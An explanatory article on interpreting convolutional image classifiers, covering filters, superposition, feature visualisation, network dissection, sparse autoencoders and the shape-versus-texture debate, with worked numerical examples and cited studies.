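# Interpretability of convolutional neural network image classifiers

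## What does a convolutional classifier do, and what counts as explaining it?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns the pixels of an image into an output, most often a label, by sliding many small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters, but a training procedure sets the values inside them from example images. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima described an ancestor of the design that was inspired by studies of the visual cortex of cats. Yann LeCun's group was training whole networks of this kind by 1989, and from 1996 several American banks used one to read cheques. Interpretability researchers study how a person could find out why such a network gave an image the label it did. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) connect the growth of this research with the use of image recognition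 in medicine and driving, where people need to diagnose its failures.

CNNs now compete with two newer designs. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen models on 625 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. On the original labels, the transformer EVA-02 scored 90.1%, the CNN EfficientNet-L2 88.2%, the vision-language model SigLIP 2 84.1% and GPT-4o, a since-replaced 2024 model from OpenAI, 76.4%. After annotators corrected the labels, the scores were 90.0%, 88.9%, 87.1% and 82.4%, respectively. CNNs and transformers of similar size differ little. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report 83.8% for the CNN ConvNeXt-B and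 84.2% for their own transformer. They also note that large vision-language systems such as Qwen3-VL use transformers to encode images. CNNs are still widely used where hardware or data is limited. They dominate low-power microcontrollers, according to Le, Le and Vo (2026) in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, who add that older accelerator chips lack the memory or operations that transformers need. Factories inspect goods with the largely convolutional YOLO detectors, according to *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026). In medicine, CNNs often do better than transformers on smaller tasks with little data, according to the review *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026). That advantage can disappear with more data. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026)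 found that on cell images, the performance of CNNs levelled off below that of the best large pretrained models.

### From pixels to a label

Take a colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels on each side. The network receives it as three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer applies its filters to them. At each position the computer multiplies every weight in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a filter for vertical edges, beside a small greyscale patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

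```
patch                filter
1  1  1  9  9        -1  0  1
1  1  1  9  9        -1  0  1
1  1  1  9  9        -1  0  1
```

At the far left of the patch the filter covers nine pixels of value 1. Its left column contributes −3 and its right column +3, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the right column lies over three 9s, and the sum is −3 + 27 = 24. The last position also gives 24. The values 0, 24, 24 are a piece of the filter's feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces as it moves across the image. A uniform area gives 0, a change from dark to bright gives a large positive number, and the mirror image of this patch would give −24. In general, the value at row i and column j is

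y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

where x is the input, w holds the filter's weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and the sum runs over the filter's rows u, its columns v and the input's channels c (three for a colour image).

Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, likens this operation to template matching, because the sum is large where the patch resembles the filter. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Displayed as small pictures, they show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. A filter and its feature map together form a unit of the layer. A unit needs few weights because it reuses them at every position. A 5 by 5 filter on a greyscale image has 25 weights, whereas a neuron with a separate connection to every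 pixel of a 100 by 100 image would have 10,000.

The network next applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The 24 stays and the −24 becomes 0, so this unit outputs 0 at a bright-to-dark edge, and another filter has to detect it. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, any stack of convolutional layers would reduce to a single linear operation. Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, often 2 by 2, so a block of 0, 24, 0 and 24 becomes 24, which still indicates an edge but not its exact position.

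Filters in the second layer run over the feature maps of the first instead of over pixels, so they can combine edges into corners and curves. If the first layer produces 96 feature maps, a 3 by 3 filter in the second has 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights. The area of the image that can affect a single value grows with depth. With two stacked 3 by 3 layers, it is 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling widens it further.

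Wan and colleagues divide the network into a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a classifier head, which turns the features into a label. In many CNNs, the backbone ends by averaging each remaining feature map into one number. The head is a linear layer. For each class, it multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds the products to get the class's raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

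| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| car | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, since only the differences between logits matter. Even a photograph of a teapot would get three probabilities that sum to one. This is flat classification, which compares all labels at once, whereas a class tree would reach "cat" through broader groups such as "animal". Asare (2026) notes in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* that networks trained with softmax are often miscalibrated, meaning that their probabilities do not match how often they are right. A probability of 0.844 therefore does not mean that the network is right on 84% of such images.

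### How training sets the filters

I wrote the edge filter above by hand; in a real network training starts from random weights.

For each labelled image, the computer calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.17; if the correct label had been "dog", it would have been 2.17. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It starts with the gradient for each logit, which is that class's probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. Here the values are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for car, so a step against the gradient raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. From these values, the chain rule gives the gradient for the weights in every filter. The computer then adjusts each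 weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many images.

Training does not score a filter on whether a person could name what it responds to. Edge filters appear in the first layer because they help to lower the loss, and Shahroudnejad reports that they appear there whatever the architecture. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a model can minimise error through correlation alone. He cites a model, not an image classifier, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

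The same calculus also works with the weights held fixed and the pixels allowed to vary. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel then measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the edge filter, brightening a pixel under the right column by 1 adds 1 to the sum, brightening one under the left column subtracts 1, and brightening one under the middle column has no effect. Many heat maps, which score how much each part of an image mattered to an output, start from gradients like these. But gradients describe only small changes. Where ReLU has turned −24 into 0, the gradient is 0 for all nine pixels because a slight change leaves the output at 0, even though a different patch in the same place could produce 24. Lipton similarly warns that the map of gradients may look quite different after moving one pixel.

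### What an explanation may be asked to do

The network's arithmetic is, in one sense, a full account of every prediction. But even ConvNeXt-T, a small CNN, needs about 4.5 billion operations for one image, according to Wang and colleagues. Lipton's strictest kind of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, and no modern CNN comes close. Any usable explanation has to leave out most of the computation, and the methods differ in what they keep.

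Explanations differ in scope. A doctor looking at an X-ray wants a local explanation, which gives the reasons for that patient's result. Someone certifying the system may want a global explanation, which covers its decision rules as a whole. Wan and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a zoologist asks which features the model relies on for one species of bird. An accurate explanation for one image may not hold for the next, so a set of local explanations does not necessarily provide a global one.

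Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the network. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied to a network that engineers trained without regard to being explained. Lipton notes that this approach is attractive because it doesn't reduce accuracy. With built-in interpretability, the steps shown to the user are the steps that produce the prediction, which should leave less room for the explanation to differ from the computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against assuming this, and recommends testing built-in explanations the same way as post-hoc ones. Language-model researchers, for example, had regarded attention weights, which set how much each word contributes at a given step, as interpretable by design until later experiments cast doubt on this. Checking what a method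 does can also be laborious. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* (Hasić and Krivić, 2026) examined 81 code repositories and found that two-thirds were inconsistent with the papers they accompanied.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of explanations that authors often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

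Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "kingfisher", and a second network takes the photograph and the label and generates a reason. This second network was trained on sentences by birdwatchers, and it produces "blue back and long, straight bill". A birdwatcher would agree, but the classifier's high kingfisher score may have come from the river behind the bird, if most kingfisher photographs in its training data included water. The second network would produce the same sentence either way, because it receives nothing from inside the classifier. To find out what produced the score, someone has to intervene by painting out the river, then the bill, and comparing how far the kingfisher logit falls each time.

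A reader's approval cannot replace that experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They illustrate the harm this mistake can do with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes it gives the model's actual reason. A check must also be one that explanations can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised.

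Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation, so it will differ from what the network computes on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the competing measures all assess how accurately an explanation describes the model's scores, but use different comparison inputs. It also argues that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, "without the river, the kingfisher logit falls by more than half" is easier to test than "the river mattered."

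### Two working definitions of interpretability

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers used the word in a quasi-mathematical way without defining it, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) still describes the definition as unsettled. That paper uses a common definition from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

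In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) define interpretability by whether people can predict a model's output, follow it when that benefits them, and tell when it has made a sizable mistake. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients. People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at guessing its output, but they followed it no more closely than others did. In the first experiment, participants who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting the model when it priced two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing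 out the unusual apartments, the difference nearly disappeared.

The study used apartment prices rather than images, and its participants were laypeople, but the result shows that the two definitions differ. The visible coefficients presented the model in understandable terms, yet they made people worse at noticing errors. Helping people notice errors doesn't make an explanation faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but sensible-looking words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to distrust the classifier, even though every highlight would misrepresent how it works.

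## Why can't people read its reasons from its units and weights?

Anyone with a trained CNN's file can read every weight in it, but there are millions of them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) lists 6.8 million parameters for GoogLeNet, a 2014 CNN also called InceptionV1, and 89 million for ConvNeXt-B. At one number a second without breaks, reading GoogLeNet would take about eleven weeks and ConvNeXt-B nearly three years. The bigger obstacle is that a single weight, unlike a line in a telephone directory, usually doesn't make sense by itself.

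### Why one weight means so little

In the apartment-price model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants, a coefficient had a plain meaning, such as the extra dollars for one more bathroom. A pixel has no fixed meaning, since the red value at row 112, column 80 may belong to a cat's ear in one photograph and to a curtain in the next. Moving the camera slightly also changes what the pixel shows without changing the correct label.

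People can avoid this problem when they can name the relevant measurements in advance. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, looked for solitons, waves that appear as narrow dark dips in images of an ultracold gas. They compared a CNN with a model that adds up separate contributions from a few physically meaningful image features, and report that the simpler model matched or surpassed the CNN. But physicists already knew what a soliton should look like, and a similar list of features would be much harder to write for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

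Deeper layers take feature maps as inputs instead of pixels, which would help if each map stood for something nameable. Even then, the effect of a weight would depend on the image, because of ReLU. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, and two units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x + y − 4)
h2 = ReLU(y − x)
logit = 3·h1 − 2·h2
```

| x | y | h1 | h2 | Logit | Change in logit if y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
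| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | +3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, yet a brighter y can count for the class, count against it or make no difference. The network follows one linear formula while the same units stay above zero, and a different one when a unit switches on or off. Two ReLUs allow up to four combinations of on and off, and ten allow up to 1,024. A CNN has many more ReLUs, because it applies one at every position of every feature map.

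Evidence for a label also comes from many units at once. Researchers test how much one unit matters by ablating it (setting its output to zero) and measuring the change in accuracy. Ablation experiments had suggested that units highly selective for one class may even harm a network's performance, so studying them could mislead. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that such units are crucial for recognising specific classes, and that the two findings are compatible. Overall accuracy can easily hide the loss of one class. If a network with 1,000 equally common classes went from 80% to 0% on one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points.

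### Units with several meanings

The remaining obstacle, which has received the most study, is that one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. The unit responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Such units, called polysemantic, make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider separately.

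One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature a combination of units. "Feature" here means a property of the input, such as a floppy ear. A combination of units is a direction in a space that has one axis per unit, and directions can outnumber axes. Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features. It can use three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

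| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| flower | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 takes the value 0.5 for both a cat's face and a car's front, so telling them apart requires looking at unit 2.

A later layer can recover a feature by multiplying each stored value by the matching value in that feature's own pair and adding the products. If the image contains only a cat's face, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87). The cat reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the car reading is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the flower reading is also −0.5. The two negative values are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows (the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5). ReLU sets both to zero, which leaves only the correct cat reading. When a cat's face and a car's front appear together, the stored pair is (1, 0), and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are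 recovered at half strength. When all three features appear, their pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as for an image with none of them.

This scheme works if the features rarely occur together. If each is present at 1% of image positions, independently of the others, then 99% of the positions with any feature have only one. If each is present at half the positions, that share drops to 43%.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) derives why a nonlinearity matters. In a linear network, each overlap between features adds its square to the loss. Three equally important features have six overlaps, counting each pair in both directions, which add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one feature adds only 1, so a linear network does better to drop it. With ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is present, so keeping all three becomes worthwhile.

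They also trained small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones an axis each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% they represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Real layers have hundreds of units, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the potential for packing features together is far greater. But the data were synthetic, and these networks applied ReLU only when reading the features back, which is why the stored values above can be negative. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

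### Attempts to read the units

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what activates a unit. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts each pixel slightly along the gradient of the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) prefers this to just collecting photographs that activate the unit, because optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany it. Similar photographs might activate a unit that responds to water and one that responds to kingfishers, but the pictures made for the two units should differ.

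Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that the network responds to strongly. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained variation, or shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. They can also restrict the search to pictures from a generative model, which gives the most realistic results but makes it unclear how much of the picture came from the generator. Whichever method is used, a single picture can mislead. One InceptionV1 unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until a search for several different pictures suggested that it mostly responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated it most strongly included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

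*Network Dissection* (2017) scores how well each unit matches a concept, so researchers don't have to judge this by eye. It uses Broden, a collection of images with pixel-level labels for concepts such as colours, materials and objects. For each unit, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed, and marks the areas above it. It then compares these areas with the areas that people labelled with each concept by calculating the intersection over union, which is the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

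That is a low threshold. If a unit's active area and the labelled area each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough, since 8 / 192 is about 0.042. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied the method to VGG-16, a CNN that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training data contained no object labels. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes.

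*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical, noting that even in ResNet, which the method's inventors rated the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units exceed 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. The labels can be wrong, too, because the method can only choose from its own vocabulary. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit that best matches "cat" but appears to detect whiskers pointing left. *CoSy* (2024) notes that extending the vocabulary requires more images with pixel-level labels.

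Olah and colleagues tried to find out how the network uses its units by following the weights between them. They call a group of connected units a circuit. A person who knows what two connected units respond to can begin to interpret the weight between them. In InceptionV1, units that detect curves of a particular orientation get their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, and the large positive weights lie along a curve. Connections from early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights. The researchers used this account to set weights by hand, without copying the trained ones, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

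Another circuit detects cars. A unit in a middle layer has positive connections to window detectors in the upper part of its filter and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so it responds most where windows sit above wheels. This is close to a reason that a person could read. The next layer, however, has no dedicated car unit. Information about cars, which had its own unit, now goes into several units that mostly detect dogs. Superposition would predict this mixing, since cars and dogs' heads seldom occupy the same place in a photograph.

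The curve detectors are the best evidence that people can read units, because several independent checks gave the same result: synthetic pictures, real photographs, drawn curves at measured angles, the incoming weights, the later units that use them, and the handmade copy. Researchers have studied few other units as closely. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours of work and say they have only begun to understand one model. Even for curve detectors, they found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

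### Can other people read them?

Researchers who have studied a unit for weeks may see a pattern that others do not, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested people with no stake in the answer. They chose seven CNNs and two vision transformers and drew about 84 units at random from each. More than 1,900 workers recruited online saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would give 50% correct. The experiment collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

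The comparison tested whether larger networks or more training data make units easier to understand, and neither did. Size might have helped because, if polysemantic units result from a shortage of units, larger networks might have room for one feature per unit. Networks trained on more data might have come to use features more like ours. With natural photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all the networks, from GoogLeNet to one with thirteen times as many parameters, and whether the training set had 1 million or 400 million images. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, did not predict how well people understood the units.

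Even the 80% score overstates how well people understand the units, because the test used the two photographs in all of ImageNet that activated each unit most and least, which made the choice as easy as possible. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the CNNs with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which are still far from typical, scores dropped sharply. A person may therefore recognise what activates a unit most strongly and still have a poor idea of what it does on most images.

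Synthetic pictures from feature visualisation helped people less than natural photographs did for every network tested, and on the slightly harder task people using them performed close to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed individual units are the right thing to look at. If features correspond to directions across many units, people could fail this test even though the network contains features they would understand.

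### Pictures of the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a more basic problem with feature visualisation: the picture may have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They demonstrated this by rigging a network. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during feature visualisation. In effect, the added units then compute

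```
B = ReLU(D − 1000·E)
C = ReLU(F − 1000·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

where 1000 stands for any sufficiently large number. Given a photograph with F = 9 and D = 2, B is 0, C is 9 and A is 9, exactly as if the doughnut unit were not there. During visualisation E is 0, which shuts off C instead, so the optimiser raises D and paints a doughnut. An inspector would conclude that A detects doughnuts, when on every real photograph it detects feathers.

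The same trick works with a fixed pattern in place of the doughnut unit. Geirhos and colleagues made the units in the last layer of InceptionV1 produce arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another method, which needs no separate classifier, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without reducing the network's accuracy.

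Such sabotage requires access to the network, so it matters mainly to an outside auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. The researchers next examined an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with. They fed the synthetic picture for each class through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0, meaning that a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

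A synthetic cat's wrong edges and colours could explain low scores in the layers that detect those features, but the scores are also low in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. This undermines the assumption that a picture which activates a unit must do so by the same route through the network as a photograph. The check covered only the output classes of one network, so it does not prove that the picture of a curve detector is wrong.

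Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no refinement of the technique can be guaranteed to work in general. A visualisation finds the input where a function reaches its maximum, but two functions can have the same maximum and minimum and differ almost everywhere else, even if they are made of linear pieces like those that ReLU produces. In the worst case, someone who has seen the pictures cannot tell whether a new photograph will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. Trained networks may not be the worst case, and the workers' 80% with natural photographs suggests that images that strongly excite a unit carry some information about it. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside real examples.

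### Looking for directions instead of units

If superposition is the reason that units are hard to read, the remedy is to find the directions in which features lie. Sparse autoencoders are small additional networks that search for them. At each position in an image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one from each unit. The autoencoder converts this list x into a longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original as

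x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction, b is a constant, and training sets all of them. Training reduces the error in the reconstruction and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values.

The penalty favours meaningful directions. In the two-unit example, a cat's face gives (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions were the two units themselves would need the values 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. One with a direction for "cat face" would need only a single value of 1. Over many images, most of the stored pairs would lie along three spokes, so using those spokes as the directions would give the smallest total penalty. The autoencoder gets no labels, so a person still has to work out what each direction means.

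Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the first five layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as units. Gorton found orientations to which no single unit responded, although Olah and colleagues had described the curve detectors as together covering every orientation. Autoencoder features filled several of these gaps, which showed that the network already had those curve detectors as combinations of units. This is stronger evidence than a picture, because Gorton tested the features with drawn curves of known angle and radius.

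The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units into separate features. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and fine striped patterns. Another, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a fault of the autoencoder. When she trained other autoencoders with a heavier penalty, the third feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

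The later layers are harder to interpret. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 32 largest feature values at each position. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty and leaves fewer features that never activate. InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and in two of the middle layers the branch with 5 by 5 filters specialises in animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. Bozoukov traced one circuit from features for animals facing left and right, through a feature for animal faces, to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

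Both papers give examples of features rather than a full list. Gorton believes her examples are representative but does not try to show it systematically. She also trained her main autoencoders on one branch at a time and later found that many features extend across branches, so those autoencoders must have missed some. Outside the curve detectors, both authors interpret features largely through real examples and feature visualisation, so the problem that Geirhos and colleagues identified applies here too.

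Researchers also choose the number of features. In vision-language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found more units with a single meaning when the autoencoder was larger, and no one knows at what size the list would be complete. A second autoencoder may not find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Gorton found matching curve features under different penalties, but neither she nor Bozoukov reports how many features return when training starts from different random weights. They also do not report whether InceptionV1 would give the same labels if the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its activations. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the network's behaviour the new features account for.

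## What visual evidence does the network rely on?

Researchers can also study a network without examining its units, by changing the image and recording how the output changes. Such experiments show that a network can label an image correctly using evidence a person would not think to use. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that a CNN they had designed to be easy to inspect often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up a tench, so fingers predict the label well in ImageNet, and the network's accuracy alone would not have revealed that it relied on them.

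### Shape against texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers assumed that CNNs did too, by combining edges into wheels and wheels into cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption, first with silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs did much worse than people on these, but the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The paper therefore also tested images whose shape and texture pointed to different labels. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. A ResNet-50 gave that image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

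The full test had 1,280 such images in 16 categories, made from pictures that all four CNNs in the comparison classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. These are the shares of answers that followed each cue, leaving out answers that matched neither:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
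| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore shape and answer by texture, but these people still chose the shape quite often. The researchers concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

They also found that the bias depends on the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. It gave the shape answer 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original images. Some researchers still attribute the bias to convolution itself, including Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. Their results also show that relying more on shape doesn't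 always improve accuracy. They compared a standard CNN with one whose filters had gaps between the weights, so that each filter covered a wider area, which favours shape. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds, where the coat presumably matters, from 71.5% to 45.0%.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so networks that gave a "texture" answer may have been responding to those instead. It also spread the texture over the background, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

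They also object to the forced choice. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still manage well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

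| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |

The standard ResNet50 classified images fairly well when texture was reduced but very badly when local shape was disrupted. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the training images, removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture. It did not help EfficientNet or MobileNetV3, two CNNs designed to need little computation, which kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

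The table's comparison of texture and shape is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore come from how much they weakened each cue. They acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could mislead a network. Some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared networks trained this way for the test.

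The test images were also unusually easy, since most were those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Across all ImageNet classes, the average accuracy retained was 62% with texture reduced and 24% with local shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape still did more harm than reducing texture, but texture matters more than the smaller test implied. The human figures come from a small group, and each person saw only one version of each image, so about four people judged any given version.

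The dispute is partly about what to call texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any area whose statistics are much the same throughout, so they count a photograph full of bottles as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outlines of those bottles as local shape. Both experiments suggest that a CNN with standard training depends more than people do on small-scale detail, but Burgert and colleagues are more persuasive in arguing that the original experiment cannot settle whether that detail is texture.

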